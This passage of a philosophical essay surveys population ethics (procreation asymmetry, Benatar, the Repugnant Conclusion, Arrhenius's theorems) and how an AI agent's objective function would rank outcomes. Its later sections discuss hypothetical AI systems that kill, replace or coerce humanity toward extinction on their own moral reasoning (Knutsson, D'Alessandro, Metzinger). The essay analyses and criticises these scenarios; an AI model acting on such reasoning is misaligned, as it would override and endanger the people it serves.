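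It also leads to what Parfit called the non-identity problem. In Frick's example, a woman can conceive now and have a moderately happy child, or wait, at no disadvantage to herself, and have a different, very happy child. Almost everyone thinks she should have the happier child. Yet having the other one makes nobody worse off, because that child has a good life and could not have had a better one. The same problem arises in public policy. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes a carbon policy that would slightly burden the 8 billion people alive now and greatly raise welfare two centuries later. The policy would also change when people conceive, so the trillions living well under it would be different people from those who would have lived without it.

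Some philosophers have tried to capture the asymmetry by counting only some people's welfare, and Frick finds the same weakness in each attempt. Presentists, for example, count only the welfare of people alive now. Their view explains why we needn't create happy people, but it also implies that a future child's misery gives us no reason to avoid conceiving that child.

Necessitarians count only people who will exist whatever the agent does. Ben Bradley has described a version that counts everyone's suffering but counts happiness only for people who will exist anyway. An agent following this rule would score Growth at 50 units below Today, as the asymmetry requires. But the agent would see no reason for the woman to have the happier child, since each child's existence depends on her choice. The rule also restates the asymmetry more than it explains it.

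Actualists count the interests of only those people who ever live, given what the agent actually does. A miserable child, once created, has a complaint, whereas a happy child who is never created does not exist to complain. This seems to explain why the two cases differ, but it has a strange result when every option is bad. Suppose an agent must create either J, who would live in agony for 25 years, or K, who would live in agony for 50. If it creates J, only J's interests count, so it should have created K. If it creates K, only K's interests count, so it should have created J. Either choice is wrong, even though creating J is plainly less bad.

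Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, draws a more modest conclusion. He shares the complaint that utilitarians treat people as containers for happiness, and illustrates it with Parfit's image of a heap of bottles that might hold the most milk even though each contains only a single drop. He thinks happiness matters because it is good for the person who has it. Since he doubts that existing can be better for someone than not existing, he concludes that utilitarians should compare only populations of the same size. They could then rank Relief against Boost but could not compare either with Growth.

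### Conditional reasons

Frick thinks these views go wrong because they keep classical utilitarianism's assumption that welfare is something to promote by whatever means produces more of it. He compares having children to making promises. People should keep the promises they make and avoid making promises they can't keep, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them. Similarly, it would be absurd to create people so that they could treat one another justly.

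Frick argues that we have no reason to create happy people. He starts from the claim that people's welfare matters because people matter, and he holds that people matter because of properties such as the ability to choose their own ends. Someone who never exists has no properties. So if an agent doesn't create a person who would have been happy, there is nobody whose lack of happiness is a moral concern.

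Frick also has to explain why a possible child's misery counts against creating that child. He appeals to a conditional reason to make it true that *if* we create a person, that person has a life worth living. We can comply by creating a happy person or by creating nobody. If any child we had would be miserable, we can comply only by having no child. In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), Frick claims that the resulting theory also solves the non-identity problem.

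This account has attracted a lot of criticism. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find it more plausible than earlier accounts but dispute how much it explains. Aaron (2022) argues that the analogy with promises fails, and that we could have reasons to create happy people even if all our reasons to benefit people are reasons to act for their sake. The blog post *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons based on states of affairs with reasons based on people.

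Frick shows that Today leaves no absent person with a complaint. But in Growth, the fifty happy people exist, they matter, and their lives are good for them. An agent could choose Growth for their sake without believing that Today would have wronged them. Frick has to deny that their good lives are a reason to choose Growth, while accepting that the misery of the other five, who also exist only in Growth, is a reason against it. Aaron's later paper, *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (2023), offers a rival explanation of both.

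### Satisfied wishes and absent pleasures

Christoph Fehige derives the asymmetry from a theory of what makes any life go well. He holds that a frustrated preference is bad but that a satisfied one is no better than having no preference. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." In his best-known example, someone gives Kate a pill that makes her want the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House to be red, and then paints the tree red. Kate now has one more satisfied preference, but it is hard to see how she is better off.

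If Fehige is right, a person who gets everything they want is only as well off as someone who wants nothing, so creating that person does no good. This is convincing for a pointless wish caused by a pill, but less so for music or friendship, which people often enjoy without having wanted them beforehand. Sidgwick's reply to Epicurus also applies here. If ordinary activities can lift someone well above neutral, there is more to a good life than having no unsatisfied wishes.

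The theory also makes it very hard to justify having children. Chao (2012), in *Negative Average Preference Utilitarianism*, notes that an agent that minimised total preference frustration could allow a birth only if the child would never have a frustrated preference. He proposes minimising the average instead, so that people may have children whose lives will contain less frustration than usual. But averages can improve while more people suffer. If we apply his idea to suffering in the invented world, Growth lowers the average from 1 unit per person to about 0.97, so it counts as an improvement even though it adds five miserable people. In a world where everyone was in torment, adding people in slightly milder torment would also count as an improvement.

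David Benatar, in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), argues that coming into existence is always a harm unless the life contains nothing bad at all. He compares a person's existence with their never existing:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar thinks that never existing is better than existing with regard to pain, and that existing has no advantage with regard to pleasure, because nobody is deprived of the pleasure that a non-existent person lacks. Never existing is therefore better overall, however much pleasure the life would contain. He supports this view partly by arguing that it explains the procreation asymmetry. He also points out that we feel sorry for distant people who are suffering but do not grieve for the happy people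 who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

Critics ask how the absence of pain can be good when there is nobody for whom it is good. Benatar answers that we can judge this absence by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. But that person would also have had an interest in pleasure, so by the same standard the absence of pleasure looks bad.

He replies with an analogy about two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but has the capacity to recover quickly, while Healthy lacks this capacity but never falls ill. The capacity is good for Sick, yet it gives Sick no advantage over Healthy. This is true, but only because the capacity has no use except to end illness. Pleasure would be like that only if it did nothing except remove some lack or discomfort, and Sidgwick denied that this is all pleasure does.

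Nebel, in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, considers the less sweeping position that a miserable life is worse for a person than not existing, but a happy life is not better. He begins with a similar asymmetry about early death, explains it by treating some goods as conditional, and extends the explanation to coming into existence. He also has to answer the charge that his position leads to anti-natalism, the view that having children is generally wrong. Hereth suggests that the most significant objection to anti-natalism may be that people have a right to decide for themselves whether to have children. That right would limit what anyone may forbid, but it would not show that a new happy life makes the world better.

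### When some misery is certain

Defenders of the asymmetry face a problem that doesn't depend on Benatar's table. If new happiness doesn't count and new misery counts in full, Growth is 50 units worse than Today, and would be even if it added fifty billion happy people instead of fifty. Since every real generation will include some miserable people, an agent that followed this rule would judge every future generation to be bad. Frick argues that accepting the asymmetry doesn't commit anyone to anti-natalism, and most people who find Narveson's slogan plausible would want to agree.

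An agent could let new happiness cancel new misery but never count for more than that. In Growth, the 500 units of happiness would cancel the 50 units of suffering, and Growth would tie with Today. But the agent would no longer be neutral about creating happy people. If the five miserable people were certain to be born anyway, adding the fifty happy ones would raise the value of the new lives from −50 to 0, so the agent would have a reason to create the happy ones.

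Neutrality is also harder to define than it looks. If adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, then the world is equally good whether the woman has a moderately happy child, a very happy child or no child. That makes the two children equally good choices. To avoid this conclusion, an agent has to say that it can't rank a world with an extra happy person against the same world without one.

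Another difficulty is that the gaps in the ranking tend to spread. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, warns that an agent may be neutral about too much. The agent might be unable to say that Growth is better than Today even if Growth also made all of the original hundred people happier, or it might become neutral between creating good lives and creating bad ones.

McMahan has described a weaker asymmetry, on which there is more reason to prevent bad lives than to create good ones. Chappell accepts this version, which is compatible with having a moral reason to create happy people. Suppose that each unit of new happiness counts for a fraction h of a unit, while new suffering counts in full. Growth's advantage over Today is then

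500h − 50.

Growth is better than Today if h is above 0.1, better than Relief if h is above 0.3, and better than Boost if h is above 0.64. This is a workable compromise, and it no longer implies that any misery at all makes a future bad. But it requires the agent to choose another exchange rate. And if h is above zero, enough new lives that are barely worth living can make up for almost any loss to existing people.

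### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit introduced the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), starting with ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life. If each is at +90, their total welfare is 900 billion. A trillion people at +1, whose lives of "muzak and potatoes" are barely worth living, have a total of 1,000 billion, so a classical utilitarian must think the second world better.

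In a harsher version, which philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the larger world also contains people in torment. Suppose there are 100 billion of them, at −100 each, alongside 11 trillion people at +1. The suffering subtracts 10 trillion units and leaves a total of 1 trillion, which is still more than the 900 billion in the world where everyone flourishes. Thomas and many others find this conclusion more troubling than Parfit's original.

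Giving suffering extra weight doesn't prevent either result. With w = 3, the torment counts as 30 trillion units, and 31 trillion people at +1 outweigh it. The threshold view rules out the harsher version but permits the original, in which nobody suffers.

Late in his life, Parfit hoped to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion while still holding that every life worth living adds value to the world. He suggested that each extra life adds as much as the one before, but that no number of barely good lives is better than a large number of excellent ones. Thomas objects with a case involving risk. World A contains many excellent lives, Z contains many barely good ones, and Z+ is like Z but with ten times as many people. Most people would choose a guarantee of Z+ over a gamble that almost always leads to Z and very rarely to A.

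Suppose an agent starting from Z would choose Z+, which has ten times as many good lives, over a one-in-a-hundred chance of A. The step from Z to Z+ must then be worth more than a hundredth of the step from Z to A. But if extra lives never lose value, the agent can repeat the step from Z to Z+ indefinitely. A world like Z with a thousand times as many people would then be better than A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. To avoid this, Parfit would have to prefer even a one-in-a-trillion chance of A to the certainty of ten times as many good lives. Threshold views have the same problem with small risks.

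### Critical levels

Another way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to set a critical level, α, above zero, and to count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is higher than that. An agent with this view ranks outcomes by

V = Σ (wᵢ − α).

If α is 5, each life at +1 counts as −4, so adding more of them makes the world worse. The value of α doesn't affect the choice between Relief and Boost, because both involve the same number of people. Growth beats Boost if α is below about 3.3, beats Relief if it is below about 6.4, and beats Today if it is below about 8.2.

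Bader observes that a critical level makes some lives bad for the world even though they are good for the people who live them. If α is 5, adding a hundred people at +1 changes the total by −400, while adding one person in torment at −100 changes it by −105. If those were the only options, the agent would have to create the tormented person. The view therefore implies that adding people with terrible lives can be better than adding people with good ones, which Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion.

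An agent that maximised average welfare would make the same choice. The average in Today is 8. Adding a hundred people at +1 would lower it to 4.5, while adding one person at −100 would lower it only to about 6.9.

The agent could instead accept every critical level between 0 and 5 and rank two outcomes only when their ranking is the same at every level. It would then neither accept the Repugnant Conclusion nor prefer to create the tormented person. But it couldn't rule out creating that person either, because the hundred good lives are better at a level of 0 and the single terrible life is better at a level of 5. Most people will still find that much too tolerant of torment.

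Thomas notes that an agent that keeps separability, the principle that unaffected people make no difference, can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only by introducing a critical level or by giving some amounts of welfare absolute priority over others.

### Arrhenius's theorem

The failures described so far might only show that nobody has found the right formula. Arrhenius proved that no formula can satisfy everyone's intuitions, however ingenious it is. Eckersley, who uses the theorems to argue that AI systems should leave some outcomes unranked, sets out the simplest one. It has four conditions:

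- **Quality.** Some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance Addition.** Making everyone who already exists better off and adding people with lives worth living does not make a population worse.
- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any high, middle and low levels of welfare. For any group at the high level, there is some larger group at the low level such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to be at the middle level.
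- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.

Each condition sounds reasonable. Four populations show how they conflict:

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 90 | 9,000 | 90 |
| B | The same 100 at 91, and 10,000 others at 1 | 19,100 | about 1.9 |
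| C | 10,100 people at 2 | 20,200 | 2 |
| D | 10,100 people at 3 | 30,300 | 3 |

Suppose that A is a population of the kind that must exist if Quality is true, and that 10,000 people are enough for Inequality Aversion to apply. If either number were too small, the argument would work the same way with larger ones.

Moving from A to B gives each of the original hundred people one more unit of welfare and adds people whose lives are all worth living, so Dominance Addition implies that B is at least as good as A. Moving from B to C lowers the hundred from 91 to 2 in order to raise 10,000 people from 1 to 2, and Inequality Aversion implies that C is at least as good as B. C is therefore at least as good as A, although everyone in C has a life barely worth living.

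Quality would allow A and C to be equally good, so this isn't quite a contradiction yet. But everyone in D is better off than everyone in C, so by Egalitarian Dominance D is better than C, and therefore better than A. This violates Quality, which requires A to be at least as good as D because people at 3 still have very low welfare.

A classical utilitarian accepts every step in the chain and rejects Quality. An agent that maximises average welfare rejects the move from A to B, and therefore Dominance Addition, because the move lowers the average from 90 to about 1.9. An agent with a critical level of 5 also rejects this move, because the 10,000 new lives subtract 40,000 from its total.

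Thomas questions the move from B to C. Inequality Aversion implies that any loss to the best-off, however large, is acceptable if enough people at the bottom each gain a little. He denies that egalitarian intuitions support this. He describes a theory, much like the lexical one Mogensen discusses, on which A's excellent lives can be better than any number of barely good ones. This theory violates Inequality Aversion but satisfies two other egalitarian conditions that philosophers often take to be more demanding.

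Frick instead rejects the hidden assumption that how two outcomes compare never depends on which other outcomes are available. If it can depend on this, an agent cannot simply combine the verdict on A and B with the verdict on B and C, so Frick can avoid concluding that C is at least as good as A. The drawback is that adding a third option might change how the agent ranks the first two, even if nobody ever chooses the third.

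Other theorems replace Inequality Aversion with weaker conditions. Eckersley summarises one on which every complete ranking must accept the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion or one of four further results:

- Of two populations of the same size, the one that is less happy and less equal can be better.
- A population can be better than another of the same size even though everyone in it is worse off than their counterpart.
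- Adding a group of people can make the world worse even though adding a larger, worse-off group would make it better.
- No number of excellent new lives can make up for one person's falling from a barely good life to a slightly bad one.

Thomas replies that four of Arrhenius's six theorems assume that a finite number of small steps leads from an excellent life down to one barely worth living. A simple version of the argument uses the principle that a slight drop in everyone's quality of life is acceptable if the population grows enough. Applying this principle repeatedly leads from a small, flourishing population to a vast one with drab lives. Someone can avoid this result by denying that small steps can cover the whole distance, just as a supporter of the threshold view must deny that small steps connect agony to a pinprick. Thomas also thinks that the point where the important drop in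 quality occurs may be vague, which would make the argument resemble the puzzle about removing grains from a heap until it is no longer a heap.

### Living with the Repugnant Conclusion

*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement about how much the Repugnant Conclusion should matter, signed by 29 researchers, mostly philosophers and economists, including Greaves, Ord, MacAskill, Gustafsson and Broome. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that other features of a theory may prove decisive, but they do not say that the conclusion is true. They also deny that the conflict between plausible principles is a reason to doubt that ethics makes sense at all.

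The signatories reach this agreement for different reasons. Some distrust the intuition because people can't picture very large numbers and may imagine themselves among the lucky few with excellent lives. People may also think of a life "barely worth living" as a bad life, when by definition it is good. Other signatories see the impossibility theorems as strong arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. Still others doubt that anyone can say what makes a life worth living before deciding how to rank populations.

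These doubts are reasonable, but weaker when applied to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. People may find 11 trillion lives hard to picture, but those who object to a hundred billion people in torment are not mistaking a good life for a bad one. Some readers also complained that the statement's long list of signatures is not an argument. The statement is better evidence that experts consider the question open than that they have answered it.

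One of its arguments is that theories known for avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion don't always avoid it. *Repugnant conclusions* (Spears and Budolfson, 2021) shows that standard definitions leave out some cases that seem just as repugnant. The signatories mention cases in which new people join a population that the choice doesn't affect, such as everyone who lived in the past. Suppose a million past people had lives with a welfare of exactly zero. Adding a hundred people at +90 would raise the average to about 0.009, and adding 10,000 people at +1 would raise it to about 0.0099. An agent that maximised the average would therefore choose the 10,000 barely good lives.

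The signatories also suggest that a theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion without recommending anything repugnant in practice, because no agent will ever be able to create so many people. Budolfson and Spears (2022) return to this question in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy?* Eckersley, however, thinks that the same principles already conflict in decisions made by hospitals and government agencies, and that many small choices can add up to a result nobody would have accepted at the start.

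An agent with an objective function gives every outcome a number, so its ranking is complete and transitive, and the theorems imply that it must violate at least one of the four conditions somewhere. Finding a violation is therefore not enough to show that another function would be better. The agent's designers can work out its scores for A, B, C and D, see which condition fails, and decide whether they can accept that failure. Egalitarian Dominance is the hardest of the four to give up. It is more sensible to give up Quality, which depends on a judgement about enormous numbers, or Inequality Aversion, which allows huge losses for the sake of tiny gains.

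Despite the theorems, an agent can sometimes know what to do. Even if it doesn't know whether new happiness counts, it can see that Relief is better than Today, since the same people live in both. It has less reason to be confident about Growth, which is better than Relief only if new happiness counts for at least 30% as much as other happiness, or if any critical level is fairly low. But it could improve Growth by ensuring that the five miserable newcomers had lives at zero instead of −10. That change would add 50 units whichever weight or critical level it used, and the procreation asymmetry would no longer count against creating the rest.

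## Whether either aim recommends ending or replacing humanity

Growth adds people and leaves the existing hundred as they are. But an agent that ranks outcomes only by welfare has no special reason to keep those hundred alive. Critics of both aims have argued that such an agent would sometimes have to kill everyone.

R. N. Smart objected to negative utilitarianism by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Using the weapon would reduce suffering, because people who go on living are certain to suffer at least a little before they die. A ruler whose only duty was to minimise suffering would therefore have to use it. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) describes this as the most common argument against negative utilitarianism. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had published a version three years before Smart, directed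 at his own theory, which resembled the threshold view.

If Relief were unavailable in the invented world of a hundred people, an agent would choose Empty under the absolute formula, the lexical formula, or the weighted formula with w above 11.7.

### The replacement argument

Knutsson replies that classical utilitarians face a similar objection. In 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson reported that many of his colleagues had rejected classical utilitarianism partly because it implies that painlessly killing everyone and replacing them with equally happy people would not be wrong. If the replacements would be happier, a classical utilitarian agent would have a duty to kill. Knutsson observes that philosophers have barely mentioned this argument since, though they still cite Smart's.

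In a sixth option, Swap, the agent painlessly kills the hundred people and creates 150 new ones at +10 and 20 at −10. Swap has 1500 units of happiness and 200 of suffering. Its total of 1300 is higher than Growth's 1250, so a classical utilitarian must choose it. A negative utilitarian who uses the absolute or lexical formula ranks it last, because no other option contains as much suffering.

With these figures, a moderate weight on suffering avoids both results. If w is between 6 and 9, Today scores higher than either Swap or Empty. But if the 20 miserable newcomers were at zero instead of −10, Swap would beat Today at every weight.

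### Knutsson's five cases

Knutsson describes two cases that count against negative utilitarianism and three that count against the classical view, which he calls traditional utilitarianism.

| Case | What the agent can do | Which view approves |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth | Negative |
| Paradise with Suffering | Painlessly kill everyone in a paradise that would otherwise contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief | Negative |
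| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Painlessly kill everyone when the future would contain more suffering than happiness | Classical |
| Suboptimal Earth | Kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total welfare is higher, perhaps only slightly | Classical |
| Suboptimal Paradise | Do the same in a paradise with no suffering at all | Classical |

The first and third cases both involve killing without replacement. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart thought that a classical utilitarian could want to destroy the world only if he believed, like Schopenhauer, that most sentient beings are more miserable than happy. Knutsson answers that much less pessimism is needed, because a classical utilitarian counts total happiness minus suffering from now on, which could be negative even if everyone alive today were happy.

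Whether that total is negative may depend on animals. Two experts cited by Knutsson, the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields, scored the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. Norwood gave caged laying hens −8 and Shields gave them −7, but they disagreed about chickens raised for meat, which Norwood scored at 3 and Shields at −8. Chickens are so numerous that this one disagreement could change whether the total is positive or negative. Even if Shields is right, a classical utilitarian would do better to end chicken farming than to kill everyone, because ending chicken farming would remove the bad lives and keep the good ones.

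Elimination and Suboptimal Earth differ in the reason for killing. Knutsson finds killing to prevent suffering less objectionable than killing to create happiness, and he mentions people who put down injured animals and police officers who shoot someone about to commit murder. These comparisons only partly support him, because putting down the animal ends its own pain and the would-be murderer is the source of the danger. The ninety happy people in the invented world are neither in pain nor threatening anyone, so killing them to end the suffering of the other ten is more like killing bystanders.

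An agent that gives happiness no weight would end a paradise to prevent a headache. A classical utilitarian would end a paradise without any headaches if its replacement population had one more unit of happiness in total. A negative utilitarian can avoid the first result by giving happiness moderate weight, but the second follows from any positive weight, because nobody suffers before or after the replacement. Knutsson expects prioritarians to be just as vulnerable as classical utilitarians.

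Some people may welcome replacement. The utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written hopefully about humans making way for wiser and happier successors, and imagines a night sky in which each light "is a blissful robot". Knutsson notes that, as far as he knows, Tännsjö does not propose killing anyone. Most of the appeal of Tännsjö's vision comes from the gradual succession of generations, and would be lost if people were massacred to make room for the successors.

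Knutsson also defends negative utilitarianism more radically, by claiming that positive welfare does not exist. When he examines his own experience, he finds relief and excitement but nothing above neutral, even after major accomplishments. He is unsure what more he can say to people who disagree. If he is right, P is always zero and P − N equals −N. Classical and negative utilitarians would then agree about every case, including Smart's.

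Knutsson concludes that such cases give nobody a reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism unless they can explain why the classical view handles them better. He makes a good case for this, but the conclusion is limited, because someone who finds both views' verdicts appalling can reject both views.

### When killing would backfire

Defenders of either view can reply that killing everyone would almost never have the best results in practice. A failed attempt could leave survivors in misery. If only humans died, wild animals would have more room to multiply, and nobody would be left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, it might evolve again. Knutsson also mentions that another civilisation might spread through space and cause more suffering than humans would have. But extinction would prevent humans from spreading suffering beyond Earth.

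A classical utilitarian who tried to replace humanity would probably need very advanced AI. If the AI malfunctioned, it could destroy the chance of a vast and happy future, so a careful and peaceful approach looks better. People who hold either view also have reasons to compromise with the many who would oppose them. Knutsson thinks killing everyone is about as likely to one day be the best option by one standard as by the other.

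Most of these considerations lose their force if the agent is powerful enough to succeed, because it would leave no survivors, could stop life from evolving again, and would not need to compromise with people who couldn't resist it.

An agent powerful enough to kill everyone painlessly might also be able to cure them. A lexical negative utilitarian would then prefer Relief to Empty, but only if Relief ended suffering completely and permanently. If there were even a small chance that someone would later stub a toe, they would prefer Empty. A classical utilitarian could use the same power to make existing people happier. But matter and energy are limited, and if the resources that keep one person at +13 could support two new beings at +13, replacing that person would raise the total.

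One argument that killing everyone would have bad consequences applies even to a powerful agent. In a very large universe, many agents may reason in similar ways while valuing different things. An agent that killed everyone on its planet would then have evidence that others were doing things it would consider terrible. Knutsson notes that this argument defends both views equally well. But it relies on a disputed theory of rational choice and on untestable guesses about distant agents, so it would be unwise to stake humanity's survival on it.

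### Rules that bind a powerful agent

R. M. Hare argued that people usually achieve the best results by developing firm moral dispositions, such as a refusal to kill, instead of calculating the consequences of each act. On this view, a good utilitarian could not bring herself to kill everyone.

Knutsson gives three reasons why this doesn't answer the objection. If killing everyone would have the best results, it is still the right act under the theory, even if a well-trained utilitarian couldn't do it. The best dispositions also vary from person to person, and it might be best for a president or dictator to be prepared to kill when enough welfare is at stake. Finally, if utilitarians should ever stop to calculate, they should do so when the stakes are enormous. These replies are especially strong when the agent is powerful, since the usual reasons for following simple rules are that people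 calculate badly, favour themselves and lose others' trust.

Directly penalising the harm an agent causes gives more protection. Swap raises total welfare by 500 units compared with Today, but it takes 10 units from each of the ninety happy people, or 900 in all. A penalty of λ for each unit of harm rules it out if λ is above about 0.56. If λ is 4, enough to stop Foot's driver, the new population would have to raise total welfare by more than 3600 units for the penalty to allow the replacement. An agent that could create billions of happy beings would easily exceed that, so no fixed penalty will keep ruling out replacement if the agent's power keeps growing.

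An absolute prohibition on killing would protect humanity however much good the killing would do. A familiar problem is that almost every act carries some risk of causing a death. An agent that accepts the prohibition also no longer aims simply at the best outcome, so it gives up both aims as complete guides to action.

### Adding self-rule to the reduction of suffering

In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to make negative utilitarianism safer by adding a second value, while still giving happiness no weight. He holds that people have a basic need to avoid suffering and another to run their lives according to their own will or reason, and that frustrating the second is as bad as frustrating the first, even if it causes no suffering.

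His theory also has a deferral clause, under which there is no final verdict on an act that would frustrate some people's needs less and others' more. The agent must then look for further moral considerations, including common sense and proportion. Häyry acknowledges that this clause departs from the usual utilitarian practice of adding up and minimising.

Häyry applies the theory to a Big Red Button that would make humanity vanish instantly. An agent that cared only about suffering would have a duty to press it. Häyry's theory imposes no such duty, because humanity can collectively choose to go on living despite the suffering. The theory permits people who disagree to end their own lives but not other people's. If everyone freely agreed to stop having children, extinction would be rational but still not a moral duty. Häyry also extends some protection to animals, since their instinct to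 survive may be a simple form of self-rule.

This brings the theory much closer to ordinary moral beliefs, but mostly because of the clause. Without it, an agent could press the button now to prevent many more violations of self-rule in later centuries. Häyry's treatment of the button also fits badly with his view of having children. He counts the suffering of possible children against their parents' wishes, finds a conflict and defers the case, though he leans strongly against reproduction. Humanity's survival would create billions of such children, so he should arguably defer the case of the button too. That would leave a powerful agent to decide for itself what the further considerations show.

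Akerma, in *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"*, argues that the second value is unnecessary because people already suffer when they lose control of their lives, as do many animals, such as a cow that bellows when a farmer takes away her calf. He thinks Häyry makes the second value look necessary by treating suffering as physical pain. This is unfair, because Häyry includes anguish. A negative utilitarian already counts much of the suffering that comes from losing control, but doesn't count a loss that nobody feels.

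Akerma accepts the consequences. He imagines a castaway who suffers but writes in his diary that he wants to live. Akerma believes that killing him would harm no one if it were instant and nobody ever found out. He says the same about a scientist who makes the Earth disappear in a thousandth of a second. He even concludes, though he admits it seems grotesque, that killing one person in a robbery is worse than abolishing the human race in an instant, because the robbery leaves people behind who are affected by it.

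Akerma's own examples support Häyry's case. If only felt losses matter, the agent would count no loss in an instant death, and the castaway's wish to live gives the agent a reason not to kill him only if that wish matters in itself. Akerma adds that he would not press the button himself, because he would fear that it might not work and because he could not overcome his drive to stay alive. Neither reason would stop an agent that had reliable technology and no such drive.

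### AI systems that oppose all further births

Maximising welfare can lead to such results, but giving a powerful AI strict rules against causing harm may not be safer. D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that some respectable versions of these rules could also threaten humanity.

His first example is an AI that accepts the harm-benefit asymmetry. Anyone who helps to create a person helps to cause all the pains and pleasures in that person's life. If causing harm is acceptable only when the benefits are much greater, creating someone is acceptable only if their happiness will greatly exceed their suffering. With λ at 4, their happiness must be more than five times their suffering. A life with 300 units of happiness and 100 of suffering would fail this test, although it would be well worth living. The argument is harder to dismiss than Benatar's because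 it doesn't assume that the pleasures missing from an empty world are no loss.

Applying the asymmetry within a single life is the doubtful step. Parents may have a child vaccinated although it hurts, and nobody asks whether the benefit is five times the pain. The asymmetry is more plausible when one person bears the harm and another gets the benefit. A defender could reply that vaccination protects a child from something worse, whereas someone who is never born needs no protection. Even so, an AI's designers could reasonably restrict the asymmetry to harms and benefits that fall on different people.

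D'Alessandro finds a second route to extinction in contractualism, the view that right acts are those allowed by principles nobody could reasonably reject. Many contractualists think it wrong to impose serious harm on someone without their consent. Every life contains serious harms, and nobody can consent to being born. People would presumably reject a principle that required extinction, but an AI that was certain of its reasoning might regard their objections as unreasonable.

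An AI that opposed births might do no more than refuse to assist with them. Most deontologists tell each agent to avoid doing wrong itself, not to stop others by force. D’Alessandro gives two reasons why that might not keep people safe:

- The AI may expect people to use it, or a modified version of it, to create enormous numbers of new beings, for example by settling other galaxies. Some philosophers think an agent should commit a smaller wrong now to keep itself from committing larger ones later. An AI that agreed might disable or kill the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more.
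- The AI may also want others to act rightly and try to persuade them to stop having children. It might need to convince only a few leaders who could influence or coerce everyone else. D’Alessandro doubts that extinction would count as truly voluntary if a superhumanly persuasive system had campaigned for it.

Each route requires the AI to follow its principle to an extreme conclusion without doubting the principle. D'Alessandro expects that most people would treat such a conclusion as strong evidence against the principle, and he warns that AI systems may lack the common sense and social pressure that hold people back. His argument shows that a cautious-sounding rule can be dangerous when an agent applies it literally, but it doesn't show that an AI trained on ordinary moral judgements would oppose births.

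Designers could weaken the asymmetry so that harm counted only twice as much as benefit, and the life with 300 units of happiness and 100 of suffering would then pass. D'Alessandro replies that, as the weights become more equal, the rule looks less like deontology and more like a rule for maximising good outcomes. Designers could also add a ban on catastrophic harm. They would then have to decide how much risk to allow, and a simple ban gives no guidance when every option breaks it. For example, an AI forced to choose between a thousand deaths and human extinction would still need to judge which is worse.

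### Safety before moral correctness

In 2017 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger described an entirely benevolent superintelligent AI that understands human minds and reasons about ethics better than people do. It concludes that non-existence would be best for all future conscious beings on Earth, since nobody can suffer from not existing. It also believes that people can't recognise this because evolution has given them a powerful bias in favour of existence. Metzinger presented the scenario as a thought experiment, not a prediction.

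The scenario is disturbing because the AI has the concern for others that its designers wanted. But a bias in favour of existence would only make people's reports about their own lives less reliable. To conclude that those lives are bad, the AI would still need evidence that suffering outweighs happiness, or a moral theory on which happiness doesn't count. If it had been trained to minimise suffering, its conclusion might just repeat its designers' initial assumption.

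D'Alessandro argues that designers should choose safety over moral correctness when the two conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic. He calls an AI safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger humans. He doesn't think safety must always come first when the stakes are smaller.

He points out that people can usually reverse a safety measure but can't reverse extinction. They can also never be certain that an AI is acting on the correct morality. They would have to be sure that they had chosen the right principles, that training had instilled them, that the AI could apply them, and that the shortcuts it used when it couldn't apply them directly were accurate. Someone who was 90% confident of each, and treated them as independent, would be only about 66% confident of all four. This is a very good reason to wait, even though suffering in the meantime can't be undone either, because a mistaken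 extinction would remove any chance of correcting the mistake.

D'Alessandro's other reasons apply even if the AI's moral reasoning is sound. People may have good non-moral reasons for wanting humanity to survive, such as the projects they hope to complete. There may also be no objective moral truths, in which case moral rules might be too weak to override such reasons. Finally, people may owe some loyalty to their own species. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone, and he thought humans would be right to resist them. Loyalty is the least secure of these grounds because people have often used loyalty to their own group to excuse cruelty to others, although refusing to be exterminated is much easier to defend than most things people have done out of such loyalty.

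According to D'Alessandro, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers a case in which hedonistic utilitarianism is true and a powerful AI could convert all matter, including human bodies, into "hedonium", material arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom proposed a compromise that would set aside a small part of the universe for human flourishing, even though this would slightly reduce the total value. He accepted that anyone who prefers this compromise does not put acting morally above everything else.

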